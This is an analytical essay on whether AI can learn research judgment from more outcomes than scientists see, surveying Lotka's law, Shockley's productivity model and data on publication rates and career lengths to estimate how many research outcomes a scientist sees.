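# How many research outcomes a scientist sees first-hand in a career, and what the number says about AI learning research judgment

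## The argument from the number of research outcomes

Research judgment, which many scientists call research taste, is the ability to choose well among research questions, ideas and experiments before anyone knows their results. It is a different skill from carrying out the research. Chris Olah, who used to lead OpenAI's work on understanding the insides of neural networks, makes this distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He uses "taste" to mean picking good problems and good ways to attack them, and "technique" to mean the rest, from handling pipettes to training models.

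Scientists at first used AI mostly to pursue goals that people had set, such as finding a compound that binds to a certain target. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a preprint in the philosophy of science, describes fast-growing efforts to have machine learning set the research agenda itself. Some researchers think AI will eventually do this better than people, because it can learn from far more research outcomes than any scientist sees in a career. This data-volume argument depends on how many outcomes a scientist sees first-hand, a number its proponents rarely state.

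Suppose a doctoral student in microbiology has two ideas for her thesis. One is to take a resistance gene that her lab already understands and measure how it behaves in a second species of bacterium. The lab has the strains and the methods, so she would almost certainly have a result within a year, though perhaps not one that many people would read. The other idea is to find out why a few cells in a population survive an antibiotic without carrying any resistance gene. The answer could matter a great deal, but the work could also take three years and leave her with nothing to publish. She can't test which idea is better before choosing, because that would mean doing the experiments she is choosing between.

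In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) plots problems by feasibility, in units such as the time a project will probably take, and by interest, meaning how much the project would add to knowledge. A scientist can rule out any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another. Among the remaining problems, the more interesting ones are harder, and the best choice changes over a career. A beginning student needs an easy problem that gives quick encouragement, her next project can be more ambitious, and a new head of a lab, who has to pick a field for at least ten years, might take on a grand challenge that divides into smaller projects.

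By this advice the student should start with the resistance gene. But to use the graph, she must first guess how long each of her two ideas will take and how much anyone will learn from it. Alon warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard in reality. Research judgment is the ability to make these guesses well. The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg, on the podcast Night Science, described this skill as a taste for which research is important and which yields a lot of data on a question that hardly matters.

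### The four premises

Spelled out, the data-volume argument has four premises:

1. People learn research judgment from the outcomes of research.
2. A scientist meets few such outcomes.
3. Developers can give an AI system many more.
4. More outcomes yield better judgment, if the other conditions of learning are comparable.

If all of these hold, an AI system can come to choose research better than a person does. Proponents seldom write out every step of the argument. They tend to give two or three and leave the reader to fill in the rest.

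Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, comes closest to making the full argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated researchers to read every machine learning paper ever written, think deeply about every experiment their lab has run, and learn from what each of their copies is doing. Developers could also train them to predict the results of "millions of ML experiments". His evidence that this would help is a story from an intern at a leading lab, whose supervisor, a senior researcher, kept saying there was no need to run the experiments the intern proposed because the results were already predictable. Aschenbrenner reasons that the supervisor developed this sense through years of trying things out on models, so a system with vastly more experience should have a better one. This is an analogy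 and a forecast, unsupported by measurement. He also has a financial stake in the forecast, since he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) present a more modest version of the argument as a hypothesis. They propose that people develop research intuition through experience, while language models can acquire it more efficiently by reading papers and finding patterns in the results that people would miss. They then trained a model to predict which of two ideas would do better.

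Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) begin *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* by arguing that good judgment is scarce. They write that it takes sustained research experience, and that even the people who have it usually have it in only a few fields, because there is too much to know in the rest. Their training set covers computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. So the argument from volume is also about breadth, because a scientist who has seen forty years of outcomes in one area of physics may have seen none in a neighboring area.

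Some evidence casts doubt on the idea that people learn judgment from outcomes. If experience trained judgment, we would expect experienced reviewers to agree more with each other. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers of the same work agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The average kappa was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to studies the paper cites, reviewers also do not become more reliable at later career stages or with editorial experience.

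These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and one of two veterans who disagree may well be right. A reviewer also seldom finds out what became of an idea she turned down, so twenty years of reviewing can add very few outcomes to what she knows. The findings do count against the assumption that seniority alone brings judgment.

Gong and his co-authors draw a different lesson from them. Single reviewers are noisy, but a field makes thousands of such decisions over decades, and the record of what it published, and in which journals, is consistent overall. They train models on that record, so the models learn from the pooled judgments of many people. The comparison is then between one scientist's experience and a whole discipline's record. This may be a better argument than the original, but it is slightly different, because an editor's decision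 to accept a paper is a judgment, not an outcome like a failed experiment.

People who say that a scientist sees few outcomes leave the number vague, perhaps because the claim sounds obvious. A search found no author who estimates the total for a career. Olah comes closest in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a blog post he labels a rough note. He writes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only "a few pieces of feedback" on taste each year. If "a few" means three, a forty-year career would bring 120. Alon, writing about biology, says that a typical project takes years even when it seems doable in months. At two years each, one after another, a scientist would finish twenty projects in the same forty years. Both are rough estimates that ignore lab heads who run several projects at once and the many people who leave research early. Still, the sixfold gap between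 them is reason enough to look at publication records.

AI developers can collect a large number of research outcomes, but the record is incomplete. Most of it comes from papers, which leave out the methods a lab abandoned and the data that settled nothing. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, a piece from an investor's newsletter, adds that a lab that considers five experiments and runs one gets a result only for that one. Similarly, the microbiology student will never learn how the thesis she didn't pick would have gone. She will at least know about her own failures, whereas a model trained only on papers will have little information about anyone's.

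The remaining step, from more outcomes to better judgment, depends largely on the proviso about comparable conditions. Someone who spends two years on a failed project usually has some idea why it failed, such as a wrong hypothesis, a spoiled reagent or a rival lab that finished first. A training example may record only which of two ideas won. Learners also differ in sample efficiency, meaning how much they improve per example. A person who learns a lot from each of fifty projects could in principle outperform a system that learns very little from each of fifty thousand, so the ratio of the two counts does not settle which has better judgment.

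### Runs, experiments, projects and papers

The senior researcher Aschenbrenner describes learned from experiments, while Olah's complaint about slow feedback refers to entire projects. The result of either can be called an outcome, but a scientist sees far more outcomes in a career if each experiment counts as one than if each project does.

The smallest unit is a single run, such as one plate of bacteria at one dose of antibiotic, or one training run of one model. An experiment is a set of runs that together answer a question, such as a series of doses with controls. A project is a line of work on one question that may yield no paper, one paper or several. A paper is a published account of part of that work.

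The same scientists can seem to have seen many research outcomes or few, depending on what is counted. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* studied 43 physicists who together had 18,235 publications, or about 424 each. Their careers covered 459 problem areas, roughly 11 per physicist, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 32. A problem area is bigger than a project (these physicists stayed in one for 13 years on average), so the number of projects presumably falls somewhere between. Four hundred papers is also far more than a typical scientist publishes.

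The AI side has the same trouble, with units of its own:

| Source | What counts as one outcome | How many |
|---|---|---|
| *Research Taste Exercises* | A research idea that someone has carried out | A few a year, for a person |
| *Situational Awareness* | A machine learning experiment | "Millions", as a future possibility |
| Wen and colleagues | A pair of ideas, with a label for which won on more benchmarks | 6,000 for training |
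| Tong and colleagues | A pair of papers from the same field and period, with a label for which drew more citations | 720,341 |
| Gong and colleagues | A short research pitch, with the prestige tier of the journal that published it | 2,094 to 5,593 per field |

None of the rows for AI counts projects. Wen and colleagues make their idea pairs (two research ideas, labeled by which did better) by comparing methods within one paper, so a single paper can supply more than one pair. It would be a mistake to divide 720,341 citation comparisons by a scientist's fifty or a hundred projects and report a ratio of thousands to one, because comparisons and projects are different units.

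The unit also determines how soon feedback arrives. Researchers get feedback within minutes to days on tactical choices, such as which experiment to run next, how to read a plot, or whether an odd result deserves a second look. Strategic choices, above all the choice of problem, can take months or years to prove good or bad. People therefore get better at tactics sooner, because they get feedback on many more tactical choices. Researchers who measure judgment in AI systems have to decide which kind to measure. *TasteVal* (2026) fixes the research problem in advance and scores how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions, which leaves out problem selection. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try.

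The claim that scientists see few outcomes is doubtful for tactical judgment. A machine learning researcher who starts five runs every working day will start more than 12,000 in ten years. The supervisor in Aschenbrenner's story, who could predict the result of an intern's experiment, had presumably learned from a similarly large number of runs. The story doesn't show that the supervisor could also tell which research programme would be worth five years.

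The data-volume argument applies to choosing what to work on, so the unit to count is the direct research outcome. This is the result of a project whose question or approach the scientist helped to choose, and which the scientist saw through to success, failure or abandonment. The student's thesis counts, even if she gives it up after two years. A labmate's project doesn't count, however much she hears about it at lab meetings. Neither does a project that her supervisor designed entirely and handed to her, because she can learn little about her own choices from its result.

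This definition is narrow, and people plainly learn from much more than it covers. A beginner is a bit like a neural network early in training, in that her guesses are poor but improve with examples. Her own projects supply those examples slowly. She can learn more from each project by writing down what she expects beforehand and, if it fails, working out whether bad luck, bad execution or a bad choice was to blame. She can also learn from other people's research. A mentor's advice is the quickest source, especially if she guesses the answer before asking. Papers are another, if she predicts the result before reading on, though they leave out most failures.

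Most of Olah's exercises borrow other people's judgment or results. He suggests that researchers write a list of ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and that they watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they also had. He says this feedback is worse than what they would get from doing the project, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it. In one of the replies Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy blamed most of his own research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in that, but also a risk of survivorship bias, since the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not the ones giving advice.

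Borrowed examples matter for the comparison with AI because the models in the table were trained on them. A label derived from citations or a published benchmark result is far more like what the student learns from reading than what she learns from two years of work on her own bacteria. The count of direct outcomes therefore covers only the scarcest part of a scientist's education and understates the whole.

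## Lotka's law and the typical author

Alfred Lotka, a mathematician, published the first law of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations, in 1926. He wanted to know how much scientists of different calibre contribute to progress. He started with the simplest measure, the number of papers each had published, and found that almost six in ten chemists had only one. If those chemists are typical, it follows almost trivially that a scientist sees few research outcomes first-hand. But many of them may not have been scientists for long, and a paper isn't quite the same as an outcome, so his numbers need careful interpretation.

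### What Lotka counted

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, took his chemistry data from the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, which listed practically all current work in the field. He counted only names beginning with A or B, left out firms, and credited each joint paper only to its senior author, which gave him 6,891 chemists. He then did the same for all 1,325 physicists in Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a book of tables that lists the outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900.

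| Papers (or contributions) | Share of chemists | Share of physicists | Share under an inverse square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| More than 10 | 6.1% | 3.6% | 5.8% |

Lotka plotted the number of authors against the number of papers, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. This indicates a power law, in which the number of authors is proportional to the number of papers raised to a negative power. The slope was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Rounding both to 2 gives Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². About a quarter as many people write two papers as write one, and about a ninth as many write three.

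Lotka thought it somewhat remarkable that two such different sources gave nearly the same curve. One covered almost everything chemists published in a decade, and the other covered only the highlights of physics, but for all of history. A curve that fits both can't be specific to what a scientist does in a working life.

### One distribution, two averages

Under Lotka's law, the share of authors with n papers is f(n) = C/n² for some constant C. The shares must add up to one, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.645, so C is 6/π², or about 0.61. Setting n = 1 gives f(1) = C, so the law predicts that about 61 percent of authors have exactly one paper.

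The mean number of papers per author is the sum of each n multiplied by its share of authors. Each term is n × C/n², or C/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the law, taken literally, has no finite mean. Very prolific authors are rare, but common enough to keep raising the average as the sample grows.

No one can write infinitely many papers, so we can set a maximum per author and calculate the mean. With a maximum of 100, the mean is about 3.2 papers.

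If we pick a paper at random instead of an author, the paper's author has written about 19 papers on average, according to the same law with the same maximum. Under Lotka's rule each paper has one credited author. Where every co-author gets credit, we would pick a credit at random instead of a paper.

A small example shows why the two averages differ so much. Suppose nine authors have one paper each and a tenth has 21. Together they have 30 papers, so the average author has three. But a paper picked at random will probably be one of the tenth author's, because she wrote 21 of the 30. Averaging over papers counts each author once for every paper they wrote, which gives (9 × 1 + 21 × 21)/30 = 15.

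The average over authors describes someone picked at random from the index, and even 3.2 overstates what most authors have published, since the median author has one paper. The average over papers describes the person behind a piece of research that somebody happens to read. That person is much closer to the established scientist people have in mind when they praise someone's research taste, but is far from typical of everyone who has done research. Both averages follow from the law, so a writer could quote the 3 to favor AI in the comparison, or the 19 to favor people, without misreporting it.

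The average over papers depends heavily on the maximum, though. Raising the maximum from 100 papers to 1,000 increases the average over authors only from 3.2 to 4.6, but it increases the average over papers from 19 to 134. So it's better to calculate both averages from Lotka's own table. His chemists had 22,939 papers, or 3.3 each, and the author of a randomly chosen paper had about 21 on average. Without Abderhalden, who had 346 papers in ten years, that second average drops to 16. Lotka suggested treating such totals separately because no one could have produced them unassisted.

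The papers were concentrated, but less than people sometimes claim. The 6 percent of chemists with more than ten papers wrote 43 percent of the total. Derek de Solla Price later proposed a square-root law, under which a number of authors equal to the square root of a field's total writes half of its papers. That number is 83 in Lotka's chemistry data, but the 83 most productive chemists wrote only about 18 percent of the papers.

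### Why a few scientists publish so much

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, collected publication records from research laboratories while managing a group at Bell Labs. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people can run a mile.

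He found that output followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of papers, rather than the number itself, follows a bell curve. To explain this he proposed that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. Think of a good problem.
2. Work on it.
3. Recognize a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Profit from criticism.
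7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Persist in making the changes the journal asks for.

If p₁ to p₈ are a person's chances of clearing each of the eight hurdles, her publication rate is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. The logarithm of this product is a sum, and a sum of several independent quantities tends toward a bell curve, which gives a lognormal distribution of output. Because the chances multiply, small advantages do too. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, gives the example of a researcher who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles and equal at the rest, and who will therefore publish eight papers for each of his. Someone 50 percent better at all eight would publish almost 26 times as much.

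Only some of these hurdles involve research judgment, mainly choosing the problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. The others depend on execution, writing and persistence. A scientist who chooses good problems and finishes her experiments, but can't bear to answer referees, will have many outcomes to learn from and few papers. If Shockley is right, scientists differ much more in how many papers they publish than in how many outcomes they see.

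The model leaves out other people. When an ecology blog discussed it in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, readers pointed out that collaborators can clear each other's hurdles, so a poor writer just needs a co-author who writes well. Others suggested that early success brings money and students, which make later success easier, and that this could produce the same lopsided distribution among people of similar ability. One reader thought Shockley had missed the hurdle of recognizing when a promising line of work will not pay off and dropping it. This report counts that as research judgment too, and the abandoned projects are outcomes that publication counts omit.

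A lognormal curve and a power law look alike over much of their range. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, telling them apart often takes a great deal of data, more than Lotka had. The same chapter shows a lognormal curve fitted to data on more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature, from 1969 to 2004.

Another candidate keeps Lotka's power law but predicts fewer very prolific authors. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalyzed the original chemistry data. Lotka had found his slope by fitting a straight line to the first 30 points of the graph, because the counts beyond them were too small to be stable. Statisticians now distrust this procedure, so Smolinsky used all 6,891 authors and chose the curve that made the observed counts most likely. The best-fitting pure power law had an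 exponent of 1.967, which is closer to 2 than Lotka's own estimate.

Smolinsky then added an exponential cutoff, a factor that shrinks by about 1.7 percent with each additional paper. It barely changes the expected number of authors with five papers, but it cuts the expected number with 100 papers by about four fifths. With the cutoff, the exponent fell to 1.815 and the fit improved by far more than chance would explain. He advises caution, because with thousands of data points even a small difference between two curves can look decisive in a statistical test.

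The cutoff makes a large difference to both averages. An inverse square law that runs up to Abderhalden's 346 papers gives 3.9 papers per author and 54 for the author of a random paper. Smolinsky's curve gives about 3.3 and 20 without an arbitrary maximum, and the actual figures are 3.3 and 21. The mean is infinite only under the idealized law.

We would also expect a cutoff if careers end. *Heavy-tailed distribution of the number of papers within scientific journals* found a similar shape in how many papers authors publish in a single journal. A few authors publish far more than the rest, but extremely prolific authors are rarer than under a power law. The paper reproduces this shape with a model in which authors who have already published a lot are more likely to publish again, but only until their careers end.

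Huber (2002), in *A new model that generates Lotka's law*, derived the whole distribution of output from measurable traits of individual authors. In the model, each author publishes at a constant average rate, with papers arriving at random (a Poisson process), over a career of a certain length. Most rates are low and most careers are short. Total output is roughly the rate times the career length, so the few authors with both high rates and long careers publish far more than the rest. For example, a chemist who publishes a paper every two years for four years produces about 2 papers, while one who publishes three a year for thirty years produces about 90. Their totals differ by a factor of 45, although their rates differ only by a factor of six. In simulations of three very different samples, the model's overall error was 7 percent or less.

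In this model, earlier success doesn't make anyone better at publishing, but a model with the opposite assumption gives much the same curve. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review of mathematical models, describes one in which an author's output grows exponentially, at rate λ, for as long as she works on a subject, and she has a constant chance, μ, of leaving it in any period. An author who stays for time t writes about e^(λt) papers, so the chance of staying long enough to write n papers is n^(−μ/λ). The number of authors with exactly n papers then falls roughly as 1/n^(1 + μ/λ). If authors leave at the same rate as their output grows, the exponent is 2, which is Lotka's law.

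Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, are more hopeful about inferring the cause from the curve. They sort distributions of individual output into four families and assign each its own mechanism. Lotka had warned that the shape of such a curve reveals little about its cause, and for scientific papers he seems to have been right, since steady work and success that builds on itself produce curves that are hard to tell apart. Time matters in both derivations, and in both a large share of the one-paper authors are people who didn't stay long.

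### How well the law holds in other fields

Researchers have tested Lotka's law on dozens of literatures. Huber's *The underlying process generating Lotka's Law and the statistics of exceedances* lists reports of it from fields as far apart as economics, musicology and patents. The largest recent survey, *Lotka's Law of Scientific Productivity Across the Research Disciplines* (2026), reviewed 155 articles and conference papers. These papers often reported that the law held, and whether they did so didn't depend significantly on how many studies or years they covered.

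The survey then applied the law to the people who wrote the 155 papers, and the law didn't fit. Only 9 percent of them had written more than one of the papers, while an inverse square law predicts 39 percent. This isn't surprising for such a narrow topic, since a librarian might well test Lotka's law once and then publish on other things for thirty years.

The exponent also varies a good deal. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) tested the law on the artificial intelligence literature and found an exponent of 2.84, which means that about 81 percent of authors had a single paper. An exponent of exactly 2 fit the same data badly. At 2.84 the mean no longer diverges and is about 1.5 papers per author. That is not a plausible estimate of how many papers an AI researcher writes in a career.

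Some of the tests are also hard to trust. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021), which covers research in South Africa, reports an exponent of 2.54 and a gap between data and theory about five times the permitted size. It concludes that the generalized law does not fit, but also states that authors in the field follow the exact inverse square law. Coile had already complained in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1977) that people who applied the law to the humanities and to map librarianship had misread it.

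This record supports a loose version of the law, in which most authors in any collection of papers appear once and a few appear very often. It doesn't support a fixed exponent of 2 across science. The number of papers per author also depends on how broadly one defines the field.

### Why the law gives no career total

We can use Lotka's law to estimate career output only if we assume that a person's entry in the index covers her whole career. Two imaginary chemists show how wrong that assumption can be.

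The first chemist measures a series of compounds for her master's degree in 1912, publishes the results and goes to work in a dye factory. The index correctly lists the one paper she writes in her life, but that total doesn't describe a scientific career, because she never had one. She may not have had a direct research outcome either, if her professor chose both the question and the method. If the professor was the senior author, Lotka's counting rule leaves her out of the data and adds her paper to the professor's total.

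Her professor works from 1890 to 1930 and publishes three papers every two years. The index covers ten of his forty years, so it lists 15 of his 60 papers. We could correct for this by multiplying by four, but only because we know when he started and stopped. The same correction would credit his student with four papers, when she wrote only one. A colleague of his who published many papers before 1907 and retired in 1908 might have just one in the index, and would look exactly like the student. Lotka's 3,991 one-paper chemists must include both sorts of people, in proportions we can't determine from the index.

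A longer window only partly solves the problem. Lotka's physics data run to 1900, so they cover the entire lives of physicists who had died by then, and the average is 2.6 contributions each. But the data come from Auerbach's 110-page history, which lists only outstanding work, and a physicist surely learned from many projects it left out.

People who published nothing are missing too, because a list of authors includes only people with at least one paper. Zener (1968) points out that more than a third of the laboratory staff Shockley studied published nothing in four years. Some of them were presumably still running experiments and seeing results, perhaps in industrial or government work that they had no reason to publish.

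Author names in the database are also unreliable. One person may appear under several names because of a marriage, a misspelling or a missing initial, and the database then shows several short careers instead of one long one. Two people who share a common name can also be recorded as one person. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that productive scientists are easier to identify correctly than those with only a few papers, which is partly why so many studies concentrate on unusually long careers.

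The same chapter cites a study of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 percent of them published at least one paper every year, but they produced almost 42 percent of all papers. The rest include students who left, people who started in 2010, professors who retired in 1997 and active researchers who skipped a year, so an average over all of them doesn't describe anyone's career. To describe a career, we need the two quantities Huber multiplied, publication rate and career length, measured in people who stayed in research.

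## Papers published from doctorate to retirement

People who publish more than once average only about 12 papers between their first and their last. *Productivity of a Scientist* puts a scientist's output at about two papers a year throughout the twentieth century and about 2.5 by 2015. At the 2015 rate, forty years of research would yield 100 papers, and some professors do publish that many. The average is much lower mostly because people leave research early, and partly because most of them publish fewer than 2.5 papers a year.

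### What a rate of 2.5 papers a year means

The rate comes from an analysis of 53 million authors and nearly 90 million papers. The analysis uses full counting, which credits every co-author with a whole paper. It also seems to include only people who published something that year. Suppose an ecologist publishes three papers in every even year and none in odd years. The average would include her three papers in even years and leave her out in odd years, although her real rate is 1.5 papers a year.

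The chapter attributes the rise from 2 to 2.5 to collaboration, which puts people's names on more papers without each scientist necessarily doing more research. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, checked whether any increase remains after accounting for co-authors. They used only authors who sign with three or more initials, because those names are nearly unique. Of these, 41,427 had worked in North America, western Europe, Australia or New Zealand, started publishing between 1900 and 1998, and published papers over a span of at least fifteen years. Fanelli and Larivière counted what each published in the first fifteen years.

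The number of papers per person rose, especially in recent decades, but the number of co-authors rose faster. Scientists had almost no co-authors in 1900, but came to have between two and seven per paper in every discipline outside the arts and humanities. Fanelli and Larivière divided each person's papers by the average number of co-authors and found that output was highest in the first half of the twentieth century and has declined overall. People who started in 1998 were first author on one or two fewer papers than people who started around 1950.

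Mistaking one scientist for another can't easily explain this. Such mistakes merge records and so inflate output, and they are more likely in recent decades because there are more scientists to confuse. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit within fifteen years, and it may include too few women, because women change their surnames more often than men.

A scientist today can therefore have a longer publication list than her predecessors without having seen more outcomes. The people in this sample stayed in research, yet their 760,323 papers come to only about 18 each. Even if they published all of those in their first fifteen years, they averaged 1.2 papers a year.

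### Doctoral students and postdocs

Most scientists publish their first papers during or soon after a doctorate. A student who writes a thesis by publication, in which the chapters are papers, usually finishes with a few, but one who writes a single long dissertation can graduate without publishing any of it.

*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* covers doctoral students and postdocs from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. They averaged 3.6 articles each, and the average did not change across three successive cohorts. Later cohorts published fewer articles as first author, and the average number of authors on an article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020.

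The average of 3.6 papers covers both students and postdocs. A reasonable guess is three papers for a doctorate and four for a postdoctoral position. The average comes from a leading institute in a field that publishes a lot, so a typical doctorate elsewhere may well yield fewer.

Some doctorates yield no papers, though publication databases can't show how many. If the microbiology student picks her riskier idea and ends up without a paper, she will still have seen one direct outcome. A classmate with three papers from a project their supervisor designed might have seen no direct outcomes.

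A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate who works on a temporary contract, usually in someone else's lab. The position is meant to be a short step toward a permanent job, but Menard and Shinton (2022), in *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, give an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years. At 1.2 papers a year, a researcher publishes about 4 papers in a three-year postdoc and about 14 in twelve years of temporary contracts.

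A growing share of scientists never lead a lab. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) covers careers in a period when the number of doctorates was rising and there were too few academic jobs to match. According to AdjunctNation's *New Study*, a news report on this research, the share of scientists who spent their whole academic career in supporting roles, such as lab technician, research associate or postdoc, rose from 25 percent to 60 percent between 1960 and 2010. Someone in such a job may see many results, but often from questions that other people picked.

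### How long people stay in research

*Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines* (Huang, Gates et al., 2019) reconstructs the complete publishing careers of more than 1.5 million authors who published their last paper by 2010. Men averaged 13.2 papers over 11.0 years, and women averaged 9.6 papers over 9.3 years. The average for men and women together is about 12 papers over ten and a half years.

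Men and women published at almost the same rate, about 1.3 papers a year, so most of the difference in their totals comes from how long they kept publishing. Each year 9.0 percent of the men and 10.8 percent of the women published their last paper. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues shortened randomly chosen men's careers so that men dropped out at the same rate as women of the same career age. The gap in total output shrank from 27 percent to 9 percent.

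At these dropout rates, few scientists publish for a full career. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, the average career lasts one divided by that chance, which is 1/0.09 = 11.1 years for men and 1/0.108 = 9.3 years for women. Huang and colleagues measured almost exactly these lengths. Under the same assumption, the share of men still publishing after t years is (1 − 0.09)^t, which is 15 percent after twenty years and 2 percent after forty. For women, the shares are 10 percent and 1 percent.

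We can now see where the estimate of 100 papers went wrong. Replacing forty years with ten and a half lowers it to 26. These authors also published only about 1.2 papers for each year of their careers, which lowers it again to about 12. (The average of their individual rates is slightly higher, at 1.3, because short careers raise it. Someone who publishes two papers thirteen months apart and then stops has a rate of nearly two a year.)

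Huang and colleagues left out anyone with a single paper or a career of a year or less, which raises the average. They also left out anyone still publishing after 2010, which lowers it by making recent careers look shorter than they will turn out to be. For example, the data include a chemist who published from 1985 to 1990 but not her classmate who started in the same year and is still publishing. People may also keep doing research after they stop publishing.

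Scientists seem to leave more slowly in another large dataset. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) includes 137,715 men who began publishing in 2000. After five years, 87 percent of them were still active, and 4.7 percent of those left in the following year. The rate for women was 5.2 percent. If men kept leaving at 4.7 percent a year, about 16 percent of them would reach forty years, compared with 2 percent at the rate in Huang's data. The 16 percent is a projection, because nobody who began in 2000 has had time to finish a forty-year career. The two studies may differ mainly in whom they count as having started a career.

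Among scientists who started in the 1960s, it took 35 years for half of an entering group to leave, or about 2 percent a year, according to AdjunctNation. Milojević and colleagues found that careers have since become much shorter. In *Gender differences in scientific careers*, newer cohorts also dropped out faster than older ones. Scientists with forty years of experience were fairly common two generations ago, and people may still have them in mind when they discuss research taste.

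### Scientists who publish every year

At the other extreme, fewer than 1 percent of authors published something every year from 1996 to 2011. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) used the Scopus database to identify these authors and count their papers in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*.

| Publishing pattern, 1996–2011 | Authors | Lower quartile | Median papers | Upper quartile |
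|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 150,608 | 66 | 94 | 142 |
| Every year but one | 73,145 | 41 | 53 | 71 |
| Everyone who missed at least one year | 15,002,492 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row includes the people in the second row. Of all authors, 58.2 percent published in only one of the sixteen years.

The 1 percent of scientists who published continuously were on 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. The 41.7 percent includes every paper with at least one author from this group, even if ten other people also wrote it, so it doesn't measure the group's share of the research. We can estimate the group's share of author credits instead. Its members averaged 122.7 papers and everyone else averaged 4.9, so the group had about 18 million of the 92 million credits, or 20 percent. That's a lot for 1 percent of authors, but less than half of the 41.7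 percent people usually quote.

A scientist can also miss the core without ever stopping work, because papers don't come out at regular intervals. Suppose she averages 2.5 papers a year, arriving at random. Her chance of a year without any is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent, so her chance of publishing in all sixteen years is 0.918^16, or about 25 percent. The core's median member published nearly six papers a year. When Ioannidis and colleagues instead required at least one publication in every two-year period, three times as many people qualified.

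This core is thus better evidence of how much the busiest established scientists publish than of how many people have long careers. A thirty-year career would produce about 176 papers at the core's median rate, and about 99 at the rate of the people who missed one year.

### From first faculty job to retirement

Most professors fall below that. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) matched the employment histories of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada with 200,476 publications, or about 82 per professor. Some professors had only just started, and the database was missing many older publications, so their career totals will be higher. But this is again a sample of survivors, because it leaves out anyone who had retired or left academia before 2011.

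About half of the papers came from 20 percent of the professors. Output is more evenly spread among these professors than among Lotka's chemists, as we would expect if many of his one-paper authors had left research.

Earlier studies had found that scientists' output climbs quickly to a peak and then slowly declines. Average output across all the professors roughly followed this pattern, peaking after about five years, declining slowly for another five and then holding steady. To test whether individuals followed it too, Way and colleagues took the 1,091 professors who had been in the job for 10 to 25 years and fitted two connected straight lines to each one's papers per year. The lines have slopes m₁ and m₂ and meet at year t*. A career fits the pattern if output rises (m₁ > 0), then falls (m₂ < 0) more slowly than it rose (|m₂| < m₁), and the lines meet within the first decade (t* < 10).

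Only about a fifth of the careers met all four conditions. Professors' output peaked most often in their fifth year, shortly before most universities decide on tenure, but the peak could come at any time, and for some it came in their first year or their most recent.

*Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) partly supports the older view that a researcher's output rises and then declines. It sorts careers into six shapes and finds that two of them, steady increase and rise followed by decline, describe almost three quarters of researchers. Rise followed by decline describes 65 percent of senior researchers but a much smaller share of young ones. Few people whose output rises at first can keep it rising, so many of the young researchers may follow the same path but not have reached the decline. That could explain some of the disagreement with Way's analysis, since the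 professors in it were at most 25 years into their careers and some may not have begun to decline yet.

A professor's publication rate changes over her career, and for estimating her total output, this matters more than the exact shape of the curve. Multiplying her best year by thirty would almost always overestimate the total, while multiplying her first year by thirty could overestimate or underestimate it.

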